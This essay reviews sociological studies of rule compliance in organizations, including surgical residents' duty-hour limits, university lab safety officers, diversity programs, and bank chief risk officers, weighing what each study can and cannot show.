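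Three hospitals studied over some thirty years differ in much besides these tools, so the comparison cannot establish how much the tools mattered.

Calhoun shows how an accountability system can fail. Residents there falsified their time sheets before the sheets went to the accreditor. "I would be a fool to report Calhoun and ruin my own training," one intern told Kellogg. The penalty for breaking the rule was the loss of accreditation, so a resident who told the truth put her own qualification at risk.

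### What residents reported, and to whom

Kellogg's 2011 book, which shares the title *Challenging Operations* with her dissertation, covers all three hospitals, two of which failed to make the change. Three hospitals in one region are weak evidence of the national result, but a larger survey also found many breaches.

Landrigan, Barger and colleagues, in *Interns' Compliance With Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work-Hour Limits* (2006), surveyed interns across the United States monthly in the year before the rule and the year after. The questionnaire covered many topics, including hours of work and sleep, but did not mention the limits. Of the 1,278 interns who took part in the first year of the rule, 84 percent reported hours that broke it in at least one month. Two-thirds reported a shift of more than 30 hours, and 43 percent reported averaging more than 80 hours a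 week over a month.

The 33 percent compliance figure that Kellogg cites for general surgery matches this study's results. Interns in 43 of 64 programs reported breaking the 80-hour limit, which leaves 21 programs, or 33 percent. One intern's report was enough to count a program as noncompliant, so some of the 43 may have kept to the limit most of the time. But the study had fewer than two interns per program on average, so it could easily have missed breaches in the other 21.

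Surgical programs were not unusual in breaking the 80-hour limit, either. Interns reported violations in 86 percent of the internal medicine programs, perhaps partly because larger programs had more interns in the survey. The surgeons' "iron man" ideal therefore cannot be the main reason programs broke the limit nationally.

The rule had some effect. The average intern's week fell from 70.7 hours to 66.6, and interns slept 22 minutes more a night. The share of weeks that lasted 100 hours or more fell from 11.2 percent to 3.9 percent.

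ACGME, the accreditor, reported far lower figures for the same year. Of the 2,027 existing programs it reviewed, it cited 5 percent for breaking the limits, including 2 of the 63 general surgery programs. In its survey of about 25,000 residents, 3.3 percent reported working more than 80 hours a week over the previous four weeks.

David Leach, the council's executive director, told American Medical News (2006) that the council looks for a pattern of violations, whereas the study counted a program as noncompliant after a single claim. By the study's standard, he said, 25 percent of programs would have violated the rules. The difference in standards accounts for some of the gap between the program figures, although the study found that 70 percent of programs broke the 80-hour limit at some point in the year.

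Leach's objection does not explain the difference between individual residents' answers. Of the monthly reports interns sent to Landrigan and colleagues, 21.8 percent showed hours over the 80-hour limit, more than six times the share of residents who admitted this to the accreditor. Some of the difference could be due to who took part. The accreditor surveyed residents in every year of training, while the study covered only interns who volunteered, and they made up just 7 percent of the students the researchers tried to reach in 2003. In an American Medical Association survey cited in the study, 11 percent of 1,010 residents reported working more than 80 hours a week in their latest rotation, a share between the other two.

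False reporting probably explains some of the rest. *Beat the clock* (Croasdale, 2004) mentions many anecdotal reports of programs coaching residents to lie about their hours. These reports and the Calhoun time sheets show that false reporting happened, but not how often.

Residents might have reported their hours more honestly under a different penalty. When a hospital is fined, its residents don't lose their accredited training, so they have less reason to cover up a breach. New York and Puerto Rico had their own legal limits on residents' hours, with fines for hospitals that broke them. Interns there reported shifts of more than 30 hours at 38 percent of hospitals, compared with 84 percent elsewhere. The difference in reported breaches of the 80-hour limit was much smaller (72 percent of hospitals compared with 83). Only 32 hospitals in the two places took part, and New York had also had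 longer to adapt.

### Did shorter shifts make patients safer?

Even a rule that everyone follows may not achieve its purpose. Leach himself said that a program could comply fully with the limits and still compromise patient care and residents' learning.

In 2011 the accreditor added stricter limits on single shifts, which NEJM Journal Watch gives as 16 hours for interns and 28 for more senior residents. Two large trials then tested whether patients did worse when programs could ignore the shift limits. Both were *noninferiority* trials, in which researchers decide in advance how much worse a result they would accept and then check whether they can rule out anything worse than that.

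The FIRST trial, published as *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training* (2016), randomly assigned 117 general surgery programs to standard or flexible duty-hour rules for the 2014–15 academic year. Karl Bilimoria and colleagues analyzed data on 138,691 patients and found that neither patient outcomes nor residents' satisfaction was worse under flexible hours, as HealthDay (2016) reported. Henry describes better continuity of care but some negative effects on residents' personal lives in *Findings on flexible duty hours for medical residents*. Residents knew which schedule they were on, so their opinions are weaker evidence than the patient outcomes.

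The iCOMPARE trial did much the same with 63 internal medicine programs in 2015–16. Silber, Bellini and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules*, concluded that flexible hours did not increase deaths within 30 days. The death rate in the flexible programs was 12.5 percent in the trial year and 12.6 percent before it. The trial could not rule out a meaningful increase in 30-day readmissions or long hospital stays.

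Landrigan and Czeisler (2019), in *Patient Safety under Flexible and Standard Duty-Hour Rules*, objected that the trial's researchers would treat flexible hours as acceptable unless deaths rose by more than one percentage point, from 12.5 to 13.5 percent. Many patients who die within 30 days would have died however rested their doctors were. Even if medical errors caused a quarter of the deaths, deaths from errors would have to increase by about a third to raise the total that much. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on mortality but much weaker evidence against a small one.

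The FIRST and iCOMPARE trials compared two ways of arranging a week of up to 80 hours, so neither tested the limit itself. NEJM Journal Watch notes that the flexible programs in FIRST kept the weekly maximum and the day off, and those in iCOMPARE did too. Neither trial included anything like the 120-hour weeks that interns had worked at Advent. In 2017 the accreditor allowed interns to work 24-hour shifts again but kept the 80-hour limit.

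Other evidence favors shorter shifts. Landrigan and colleagues cite a study in which interns on traditional shifts of 24 to 30 hours made significantly more serious medical errors than interns limited to 16 hours. The results are compatible with the trials, because colleagues can catch an error before it harms anyone, and shorter shifts create more handoffs in which details get lost. Much of the other evidence on fatigue comes from laboratory tests, according to *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety*, a review that distinguishes performance on such tests from harm to patients.

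The limit can also benefit residents in ways that patient outcomes do not measure. Landrigan and colleagues cite another study in which interns' odds of a car crash on the way home more than doubled after an extended shift.

### Objecting to a rule and obstructing it

Defenders of the old hours had argued that patients suffer when doctors leave partway through their care. The trials somewhat support this objection to rigid shift limits, which seem to have brought surgical patients no measurable benefit. The objection is weaker against the 80-hour week. At Advent, some of the chiefs who had raised it most forcefully decided within a year that handoffs were safe.

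The methods of the surgeons who opposed the limit made it harder to find out who was right. Calhoun's time sheets would have led the accreditor to believe that interns were working 80 hours a week when they were not, so any problems with patient care that year could have been wrongly blamed on the shorter week. National comparisons of patients before and after July 2003 have a similar weakness, because the average intern's week fell by only about four hours.

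Surgeons who thought the limit harmed training could say so openly. The rule let programs request up to 88 hours a week if they could show an educational benefit. In the first year, general surgery programs made 23 requests, and ACGME approved 18. A chief resident could not file a request alone, but he could have taken his concerns to the directors, let the interns go home on time and kept a record of what went wrong.

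## Newly hired specialists in laboratories, clinics, a school and a government agency

The interns who handed off work at Advent and Calhoun were defying surgeons who controlled their training and their next jobs. An organization can spare its junior staff that risk by hiring a specialist to apply the rule, because she doesn't depend on the people she corrects for references. But those people usually outrank her and know their own work far better than she does, so they may ignore her.

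Written policies are hard to enforce in academic laboratories. Huising and Silbey (2013), in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, call these laboratories "intractable governance sites" because faculty members have high professional standing, outsiders find the science hard to follow, and universities connect policy to practice only loosely. The professor who runs a laboratory, known as the principal investigator, has almost complete control over it.

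### Safety coordinators at a research university

Huising (2015), in *To Hive or to Hold?*, describes Eastern, her pseudonym for a major research university in the eastern United States with more than 500 laboratories. In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency inspected it and found no major violations, but nobody at Eastern could explain to the inspectors who managed compliance or how, so the good conditions they saw might not last. Eastern agreed to create a management system as part of a consent decree, a legal settlement that spared it fines and public embarrassment over minor infractions.

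Central safety experts had looked after the laboratories largely as they saw fit. Under the new system, academic departments would take over responsibility for daily compliance, and the experts would write down what they knew in manuals and checklists. Each department hired a coordinator to make sure its researchers followed the rules.

Huising and Silbey (2011), in *Governing the gap*, followed the creation and introduction of such a system for six years, evidently at the same university. They argue that a gap between rule and practice keeps reopening however well people design the system, because no written procedure can anticipate everything that happens in a laboratory. At Eastern, for example, the rules for disposing of used needles depended on whether a needle was contaminated with chemicals, biological material or something radioactive, and some needles fell under two sets of rules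 at once. When a graduate student asked one of the central experts about a needle that had both blood and radioactive material on it, she gave him the wrong answer, even after several clarifying questions.

The front-line managers in the 2011 study did not expect to eliminate the gap. They tried to keep laboratory work within an acceptable range, close to what the regulations specified. Huising and Silbey call this *relational regulation* and identify four practices in it:

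- **Narrating the gap**, or talking openly about where practice departs from the rule.
- **Inquiring without constraint**, or asking questions that go beyond one's own job.
- **Integrating pluralistic accounts**, or taking seriously the different versions that people in different positions give of the same problem.
- **Crafting pragmatic accommodations**, or finding arrangements that researchers can live with and that come close enough to the regulation.

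They conclude that compliance came from the managers' understanding of how people in the organization depended on one another, rather than from the management system itself. The journal that published the paper gave it a prize and, in an announcement quoted by MIT News, praised its account of the coordinators' "halting, uncertain problem-solving work".

Relational regulation can resemble decoupling, since in both cases managers knowingly let people depart from the rule. In decoupling, as Meyer and Rowan describe it, managers avoid inspecting the work so that they never learn what happens. A coordinator who practices relational regulation finds out exactly how far a laboratory has departed from the rule and decides whether to tolerate it. This requires good judgment about which departures are harmless, and a coordinator who is friendly with the researchers may be tempted to judge too many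 of them harmless.

### Two groups of officers in the same 71 laboratories

Huising's 2015 paper looks at the central experts, who had worked at Eastern for decades before the coordinators arrived. Health physicists, or radiation officers, oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw biological materials such as viruses and toxins. Both groups had a legal mandate and helped arrange the licenses that every laboratory needed to use these materials. Most officers in both groups had master's degrees, and a few had doctorates.

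The groups had 71 laboratories in common, so the same researchers dealt with both. This makes the comparison better controlled than one between two hospitals. Huising shadowed the officers five days a week for four months and joined in their work, including waste collection. She then returned several days a month over 22 months and conducted 61 interviews.

The biosafety officers reviewed research plans, trained researchers and inspected each laboratory once a year. They left the rest of the work to contractors, the facilities department and the laboratories. The radiation officers did all the work themselves. They delivered containers, collected waste, and checked floors and sinks for contamination at least once every two weeks. Huising calls much of this "scut", as surgical residents would have. One officer who lay under a bench to check a sink trap had a PhD in nuclear medicine, which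 she says would probably have surprised researchers.

The biosafety officers read the scientific journals, followed each laboratory's publications and hoped that researchers would see them as peers. One ran across a street to greet a famous professor and was almost hit by a car. Researchers did not see them as peers, but the officers visited too rarely to notice. The radiation officers knew that researchers did not regard them as equals. One professor introduced an officer to his laboratory by saying, "This is Mike, and he is here to tell you about some bullshit."

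The radiation officers' frequent visits let them do favors for researchers. At one meeting, a biology department spent 70 minutes discussing how to move several laboratories and learned that it would have to hire expensive outside technicians for the chemicals and biological materials. When the chair turned to radioactive materials, the radiation officer said he needed less than five minutes. If researchers stopped using the materials two days before the move, his group would check everything, pack it, move it and set it up again. Afterwards a professor thanked him and became much more welcoming when he came to inspect. Another time, the officers lent their own basement laboratory to a demanding professor during a renovation, and in return he gave them inside information about the faculty for years.

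They could also correct people privately. One officer found a contaminated needle in the trash. The researcher said her laboratory had been told to dispose of needles this way, and complained at length about the training. He listened, left her the right container, and told her to fix her own mistake. He had the whole laboratory retrained within a week, without managers ever hearing about the incident.

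The biosafety officers also found needles and broken glass in the wrong places, but they did so at the annual inspection and issued formal reprimands. Researchers who had been confused about the rules complained angrily to the managers, who took needle disposal away from the biosafety officers and asked the radiation officers to do it. The radiation officers agreed in return for more staff and money.

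The best comparison between the radiation officers and the biosafety officers is a nearly identical rule both had made, which required laboratories using certain materials to keep their doors closed. Researchers hated it because they were always carrying things in and out. One said that she and her colleagues would have to get up and close the doors about 40 times a day. When a radiation officer found a door open, he let the whole room complain, agreed that the rule was annoying and told them to close the door anyway. Over the next two days he kept putting his head in to wave. The biosafety officers reprimanded people once a year and did not know how unpopular the rule was. Researchers complained to the new coordinators, who asked which regulation required closed doors. The biosafety officers had made the rule on their own professional judgment, and no regulation required it. Eastern dropped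 the biosafety rule and replaced the signs. One of the biosafety officers told Huising, "This undercut our authority."

During the study, researchers made seven complaints about the radiation officers, who settled all seven in the laboratory. Of 13 complaints about the biosafety officers, 11 reached the managers. Huising says the radiation officers had *relational authority*, the capacity to get people to comply voluntarily. Both groups had the formal right to give orders, but researchers listened to the radiation officers because those officers had been useful to them.

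### Did the laboratories become safer?

Huising counted complaints and recorded who kept control of which tasks, but she did not measure how often laboratories broke the rules. Before the management system arrived, Eastern's records showed no difference between the two groups in accidents or failures. Her field notes describe researchers agreeing to close a door or repack a needle, but cannot show whether the door was closed the following month.

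Researchers may have kept quiet about the radiation officers for reasons other than compliance. One officer described the advantage of fixing problems on the spot: "No one complains, there is no record, no one outside the laboratory knows". As with the discrimination complaints that Edelman and colleagues studied, people elsewhere in the organization learn nothing from a problem settled this way. But the radiation officers told one another which laboratories were careless or under pressure to publish, and visited those more often, though an outside inspector would have found none of this in the files.

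Some of Huising's best evidence that menial work improves safety, and doesn't just keep people content, comes from a junior biosafety officer. The contractors who collected needles sometimes told him they had found biological waste outside laboratories that had never produced any before. This was how he discovered that several laboratories were working with pathogens without his group's knowledge. He suggested that the officers might improve compliance by collecting the waste themselves. A senior colleague saw no need, since the rules already required laboratories to register.

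It is less clear how much the relationships mattered and how much the work the officers did for researchers mattered. The radiation officers did tasks that researchers would otherwise have had to do. For biological materials, the laboratories had to buy their own supplies, sterilize the waste, label it and put it out for collection. The manager of a new research institute left a 90-minute briefing from a biosafety officer with a list of 19 things to do. Researchers might have complained less about the radiation officers simply because those officers asked less of them, much as Advent's interns found handoffs easier once another intern was there to take the work.

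The door rule suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Closing a door takes the same effort whoever demands it, yet only the biosafety officers' version of the rule reached the managers. Goodwill toward the officers therefore probably had an effect of its own, though they had earned much of it by doing other people's chores.

Goodwill can also keep a bad rule in place. The researchers had a safety argument against closed doors, since someone opening a door while carrying chemicals might spill them. Eastern reconsidered the biosafety officers' rule only because people complained loudly enough. The radiation officers' rule might also have held up under examination, but it never got one because nobody outside the group had occasion to question it.

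The radiation officers also used their position to hold off a reform. Both they and the biosafety officers had gone through the motions of complying with the management system, and neither group would write down what it knew. The managers had formal authority over these experts but lacked the expertise to identify problems in their work, so they relied on researchers' complaints. They used one complaint after another to make the biosafety officers write standard procedures, and then transferred much of the oversight to the departments. They had no such complaints to use against the radiation officers, who went on working as before. In the radiation officers' part of the university, the policy that Eastern had adopted to satisfy the EPA was mostly not put into practice.

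Huising gives some conditions for her findings. The complaints mattered only because the new system gave researchers somewhere to take them. Specialists also cannot take over menial work where another occupation already does it, as paralegals do for lawyers. An employer also has to pay for the visits, and Eastern was willing to fund radiation officers who came two or three times a month. The biosafety officers had roughly twice as many laboratories to cover across the university, and Huising does not say how many more officers would have been needed to give the same service.

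### Clinic staff who take on what professionals refuse

Many health care reforms have no particular opponents, but nobody wants to carry them out. *Brokerage Professions and Implementing Reform in an Age of Experts* (Kellogg, 2014) compares two community health centers introducing a reform related to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded health insurance in the United States. Like Kellogg's hospital studies, it is based on watching people at work.

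Kellogg found that professionals may avoid a new task if it requires information outside their expertise, conflicts with their idea of what their profession does, or seems beneath them, although sociologists who study professions often expect them to compete for new tasks. The senior residents who refused to take on routine work from interns did so for the last two reasons. If no profession takes on the new tasks, the reform is not carried out, even if nobody opposes it.

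Lower-status workers can then fill the gap by acting as brokers between the professions. Kellogg argues that for problems of this kind, brokers do better by *buffering* than by bringing the two sides together and helping each understand the other. Buffering means keeping each profession's work much as it was. The broker handles the unfamiliar information and the low-value tasks herself, instead of passing the information on or persuading a professional that the tasks are worth doing.

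A buffering broker does more of the work for professionals than the radiation officers did. The officers collected the waste, but researchers still had to close the doors and put needles in the right container. Because the broker asks professionals to change as little as possible, the reform is easier to introduce but can achieve less. Buffering would not help with a rule like the 80-hour week, which only works if senior people behave differently. The clinic also comes to depend on the broker. If it cuts her position, the professionals will not have learned how to carry on without her.

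In *Subordinate Activation Tactics*, Kellogg (2019) studies changes that professionals cannot delegate. She spent two years observing the primary care departments of two US hospitals, where managers wanted to change how professionals practiced. The changes challenged the professionals' specialized expertise, autonomy, sense of individual responsibility and preference for complex work. Managers often try to win professionals over directly, for instance by involving them in the reform. Kellogg examines how managers can instead work through *semi-professionals*, subordinate staff with less training and standing than the professionals they work beside.

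A manager may have little say over how doctors treat patients but can tell the doctors' subordinates how to do their own jobs, so it makes sense to work through the subordinates. They are in the clinic all day and can raise the new practice each time it applies. Advent's directors had tried something similar with the interns, but those who wanted to become surgeons had too much to lose. A subordinate who isn't hoping to join the profession may find it easier to remind a doctor of the rule, although the doctor can still make her working life unpleasant.

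### Hiring people who believe in the policy

Specialists can also change an organization by eventually replacing the people who ignored the rule, without winning them over. In *From Ritual to Reality*, Tilcsik (2010) studied a post-communist country's government agency that had adopted a formal budgeting method. At first the method was ceremonial, something the agency could point to when outsiders asked while officials kept setting budgets as before.

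Even an agency that uses a technical method only for show needs employees who understand it, and people trained in a method tend to think it is the right way to do things. The specialists the agency hired to keep up appearances believed in the method and disliked seeing it ignored. While they were few and junior, they could do little about it. As more arrived and some rose to senior posts, they gained the power to use the method for real decisions, and did so.

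This took years because it depended on hiring and promotion, so it is of little use to reformers who need quick results. But it shows a weakness in decoupling that Meyer and Rowan's account largely passes over. Tilcsik's agency had to bring in new people to keep up the display, and those people later ended it.

Hiring specialists does not always have this effect. In US companies, affirmative action offices survived the 1980s by taking on a new purpose, diversity management. The staff in Tilcsik's agency may have had less room to change their purpose, since a budgeting method defines compliance more exactly than an equal opportunity program does. The timing may also have helped them. After communism fell, officials trained under the old system were losing standing in much of the region, and the new staff might have won more slowly, or not at all, against more confident opponents. The study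 of one agency cannot show which of these factors mattered more.

### A principal who enforced the rules

For *The Myth Incarnate*, Hallett (2010) spent two years observing an urban elementary school in the United States. Like many schools, it had accepted the principle of accountability, which meant that teachers should follow common standards and answer for their results. In practice, teachers had long run their classrooms as they saw fit. The new principal watched classrooms closely and expected teachers to do what the accountability rules required.

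The teachers called the result "turmoil". Hallett calls their experience *epistemic distress*, a loss of the meanings and expectations they had used to understand their job and judge whether they were doing it well. They had considered themselves good teachers by the old standards, and now they were not sure what counted as good teaching. They came to remember the years before the principal arrived fondly, and they organized against her. This fits Meyer and Rowan's expectation that inspection lowers morale.

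The radiation officers helped people first, corrected them quietly and let them complain, whereas the principal relied on her authority as the teachers' boss. The teachers lost a good deal of autonomy and got little in return. Both the officers and the principal were present where people worked, but people seem to react very differently to a frequent visitor depending on whether she comes to help, for example by taking out the waste, or to check on them.

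The principal might have had a calmer school if she had behaved more like a radiation officer, but the two cases differ in at least three other ways that could also explain their different outcomes.

The rules at Eastern dealt with doors, needles and waste, which researchers regarded as peripheral to their work. A biologist can close the door and still run her experiment as planned. Accountability rules, by contrast, dealt with teaching itself. If the radiation officers had tried to tell researchers which experiments to run, a few favors would probably not have overcome the researchers' resistance.

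The teachers were also losing a freedom they had held for years, whereas radiation officers had been visiting Eastern's laboratories since 1949, so the visits were already normal when every student and technician joined. Even a tactful principal might have met resistance when she began to enforce long-ignored rules.

The principal also had more power than the radiation officers. The officers had to be accommodating because a professor could shut them out in practice. A principal can give orders, so she has less need to earn cooperation, and her approach may have followed partly from her position. Power cannot fully explain what happened at Eastern, where the biosafety officers were just as weak and did not do favors, but the difference in power makes the school and the laboratories harder to compare.

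The outcomes at the school and at Eastern are also not opposites. The rules did start to govern classrooms at the school, and Hallett presents the turmoil as a consequence of recoupling, not a sign that it had failed. The radiation officers at Eastern avoided such turmoil, but nobody measured how well researchers followed the rules. A strict reader could say that enforcement is better documented for the principal than for the officers, although there is better evidence that people liked the officers.

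So the difference in approach mostly describes the contrast between the school and the laboratories without explaining it. It does more to explain the contrast within Eastern, where the researchers, the mandates and some of the rules were the same for both groups, although even there the officers' labor and their good relations occurred together. To separate their effects, one would want to compare two principals enforcing the same rules in similar schools, only one of whom spent her first year fixing teachers' practical problems before inspecting any grade books.

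## Diversity officers and bank risk officers: does appointing someone change outcomes?

Huising and Hallett each watched one institution closely, so they could see how radiation officers or a principal dealt with the people they oversaw. To find out whether such appointments usually change anything, researchers need data on many organizations over many years. They have such data for two kinds of appointment in the United States, and the results seem to conflict. Employers that put someone in charge of diversity later had more women and black men in management, while banks that appointed a chief risk officer later held more risky derivatives.

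### Putting someone in charge of diversity

Larger private employers must report to the federal government each year how many people of each race and sex they employ in nine broad job categories, including management. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) used these reports to follow 708 workplaces between 1971 and 2002, typically for about 25 years each. The researchers asked someone at each workplace, usually a human resources manager, which of seven diversity programs it had adopted and when.

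Three of the programs are *responsibility structures*, which make a particular person or group accountable for progress. An employer can write an affirmative action plan with yearly goals and a staff member in charge of them, hire full-time diversity staff, or set up a committee or task force of people from different departments. Kalev and colleagues thought these might work best because of decoupling. When everyone shares a goal but nobody has it as their main job, production quotas and financial targets tend to take priority.

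The other four programs try to change individuals or their connections. Diversity training and diversity evaluations, which rate managers on their record on diversity, aim to counter managers' bias. Networking and mentoring programs aim to give women and minority employees the contacts that many white men already have.

Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a program, and allowed for changes that affected all workplaces in a given year. This method, called *fixed effects*, removes the effect of any lasting difference between employers, such as a long-standing preference for promoting women. They also adjusted for many factors that change over time, including an employer's size, the lawsuits it had faced and the share of women and minorities among its top managers.

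The table gives the estimated change in the odds that a manager belongs to each group, averaged over the years a program was in place. The odds are the number of managers from the group divided by the number of other managers. A dash means the estimate was not statistically significant.

| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
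| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |
| Diversity evaluations | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programs | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring programs | – | +24% | – |

Only the responsibility structures helped more than one of these groups. Training helped none of them, yet 39 percent of the workplaces offered it by 2002, while 19 percent had a committee and 11 percent had full-time diversity staff.

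Even the largest effects were small in absolute terms. A committee raised black women's share of management from 1.4 percent to 1.8 percent, or about four more black women per 1,000 managers. The government's category for managers also combines the lowest managers with top executives, so the figures don't show how far anyone rose.

The other programs tended to work better at employers that also had a responsibility structure. For example, mentoring helped black women only at those employers, and networking did less harm to black men there. The evidence is patchy, since only four of the twelve combinations of program and group (four programs, three groups) showed a statistically significant improvement.

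Training lowered the odds for both white women and black women at employers without a federal contract, but raised the odds for white women and black men at federal contractors. Kalev and colleagues suggest that federal rules led contractors to put someone in charge of compliance. But contractors may also have taken training more seriously because the government could review them. Outside pressure seems to have mattered. A discrimination lawsuit raised white women's odds by about 15 percent, somewhat more than hiring diversity staff did, although it did much less for black women and black men.

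### What the diversity data cannot separate

Employers chose when to adopt these programs, which creates a selection problem. A company may appoint a diversity officer because its leaders have just decided to promote more women. The officer would then get credit for a change that would have happened anyway. Company fixed effects do not solve this, because they control only for traits that stay constant over time, not for a new decision by the leaders.

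Kalev and colleagues also added markers for the two or three years before adoption, to detect events such as an impending lawsuit that might have caused both the program and the promotions. In a separate check, they left out every workplace that never adopted the program. The results stayed much the same, so selection probably does not explain the whole pattern. Neither check rules out the possibility that a new chief executive appointed an officer and started promoting women in the same year.

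The survey also recorded whether an employer had diversity staff, but not what those staff could do. Under federal rules, contractors were to give the person in charge "the authority, resources, support of and access to top management". Other employers may have given theirs much less. Even so, the gains for black women and black men from having diversity staff were smaller at contractors, perhaps because contractors already had someone running an affirmative action plan and a second appointment added less. The average effect covers both powerful and powerless officers, and the powerless ones may have achieved nothing.

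In a later study, *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, Kalev and Dobbin tracked more than 800 firms over more than three decades. They found that "paper" policies often had adverse effects, while task forces, mentoring and recruitment programs led by managers were highly effective. Mentoring had helped only black women in the earlier study. The new findings also suggest that a company gains more from making line managers share responsibility for diversity than from hiring a specialist to take it over. The 2006 estimates support this for women, who gained more from committees than from diversity staff, but not for black men.

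### Risk officers with rank, pay and a board behind them

A bank's chief risk officer (CRO) oversees risk across the whole bank, including the risks its traders take. Traders and executives often have a reason to make bets that improve results for several years but occasionally lose a great deal. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether a strong risk function limited such bets. They also considered that banks might appoint risk managers merely to satisfy their supervisors and leave the real power with the trading desks.

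To measure the strength of the risk function, they went through the annual filings of 72 large, publicly listed US bank holding companies and recorded six things for each year:

- whether the bank had a CRO
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
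- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's did

The researchers combined these into one index using principal component analysis, which weights each item by how it varies with the others, so they did not have to decide which matters most.

The index measures much more than whether a bank has appointed a CRO. In 1994, 40 percent of the banks had one, and by 2008 all of them did. Even in 2009, the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives at fewer than half of the banks. So by the eve of the financial crisis, most of the variation in the index probably came from the officer's standing and the board's committee.

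Their main outcome was *tail risk*, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. For the average bank this was 4.7 percent a day. Banks that had scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better profits in 2007 and 2008. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index had about 11 percent lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli then compared each bank with itself between 1995 and 2010, and the same rise in the index was associated with a 13 percent reduction in tail risk, which would lower the average bank's figure from 4.7 percent to about 4.1 percent.

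They also tried to separate the CRO's importance, measured by pay relative to the chief executive's, from the quality of the board's oversight. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with better board oversight, while higher profits were associated mainly with a better-paid CRO. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither measure had a significant link to tail risk on its own. The pay measure was crude because companies have to disclose only their five highest pay packages, so the researchers had to estimate the rest. Their evidence therefore supports strong risk oversight as a package but gives little reason to credit the CRO alone.

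### Risk officers and new derivatives

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied 157 banks from 1995 to 2010 to see how holdings of new, complex and untested derivatives changed after a bank appointed a chief risk officer (CRO). A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower defaults. A bank can use one to reduce a risk or to take on a new one. Many banks appointed CROs in response to new regulatory policies meant to control risk-taking. Holdings of the new derivatives then rose sharply, and Pernell and colleagues argue that the CROs encouraged this in two ways.

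The first concerns what the CROs wanted. Pernell explains in a University of Toronto account that risk managers had come to emphasize their ability to increase profits rather than their ability to reduce risk. According to the American Sociological Association's release on the study, banks had kept a margin between the risks they took and the most they could allow. CROs thought this margin did nothing for shareholders, and derivatives let them raise risk to the limit.

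US affirmative action offices had changed their purpose in a similar way. Experts' beliefs can also help a policy, as the budgeting specialists' beliefs did at the agency Tilcsik studied. So it matters a good deal which profession an organization hires from and what its members think the job is for.

The second mechanism is an organizational version of *moral licensing*, psychologists' term for people's tendency to feel freer to behave badly after they have done something good. Pernell and colleagues propose that managers police their own risks less once the bank has appointed a CRO, because they believe someone senior is dealing with risk. A trader who would once have worried about how a position might fare if house prices fell can now assume that the risk office has looked into it. But if the risk office relies on the trading desk's own figures, nobody has examined that possibility.

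This second mechanism is plausible but hard to demonstrate. Records of a bank's holdings cannot show what its traders were thinking, and a rise in derivatives after an appointment fits either explanation. Pernell says only that appointing CROs may have led other managers to let down their guard.

### How both bank studies could be right

Risk officers look protective in one study and harmful in the other, perhaps because the studies measure different outcomes. The period cannot explain the difference, since both cover almost the same years. A bank can hold more derivatives and still have lower tail risk if it uses some of them to hedge or keeps its positions within limits. A CRO who wanted the highest return for a given amount of risk might encourage derivatives and also stop the most reckless bets.

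Ellul and Yerramilli's results on derivatives are compatible with this. Banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk functions the following year. But a bank's score before the crisis did not significantly predict how many derivatives it held for trading during the crisis. Strong risk functions may have helped banks avoid large losses, but there is no clear sign that they kept banks out of derivatives.

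The studies also measure different things. A bank scored high on Ellul and Yerramilli's index if its CRO was senior and well paid and its board had an active, experienced risk committee. Pernell and colleagues looked at the appointment itself, which a bank can make without any of these features. If traders become less careful whenever a bank appoints a CRO, and only a CRO with standing can restrain them, then appointments could raise risk on average while strong risk functions lowered it. This seems the most natural way to reconcile the findings, but testing it would require comparing how banks' use of the same kinds of derivatives changed under strong and weak CROs.

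Selection could also produce both results without the CROs having any effect. A bank that plans to expand into derivatives has good reason to hire someone to oversee them, so appointments and derivatives would rise together. A cautious bank may both avoid large risks and give its CRO a senior position. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence that a bank's risk culture lasts. Banks with high tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions in the following years, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did.

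Comparing each bank with itself accounts for a culture that stays the same, but not for a bank that becomes more cautious and changes both its risk function and its risk-taking at once. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli used an *instrumental variable*, something that predicts the strength of a bank's risk function but should not affect its risk in any other way. Theirs was how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. Stronger risk functions were still linked to lower tail risk. But banks of similar size also tend to face the same competitors and changes in the law, so the instrument may be related to a bank's risk in other ways. Ellul and Yerramilli think that strong risk functions restrain risk-taking and that changes in a bank's appetite for risk shape both, and they say the two effects are very difficult to separate.

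### When the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board-level risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012). Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen used the law as a natural experiment in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* and found that these oversight functions had no causal effect on bank risk.

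This is better evidence on appointments than either of the earlier bank studies, because banks above the threshold had to comply. But it applies mainly to banks that had not already made the change. Many large and complex banks had set up a risk committee before the law required one, according to a working paper by Stulz and co-authors. The rest may have complied with as little disruption as possible and given the new officer little power. So the result is stronger evidence about appointments banks were forced to make than about those they made willingly.

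Stulz and co-authors also found that setting up a risk committee does not reduce a bank's risk on average, but they argue that a committee can still be valuable to shareholders. For instance, a bank that understands its risks better may reasonably decide to take more of them. That would not help the depositors or taxpayers who bear the cost if the bank fails.

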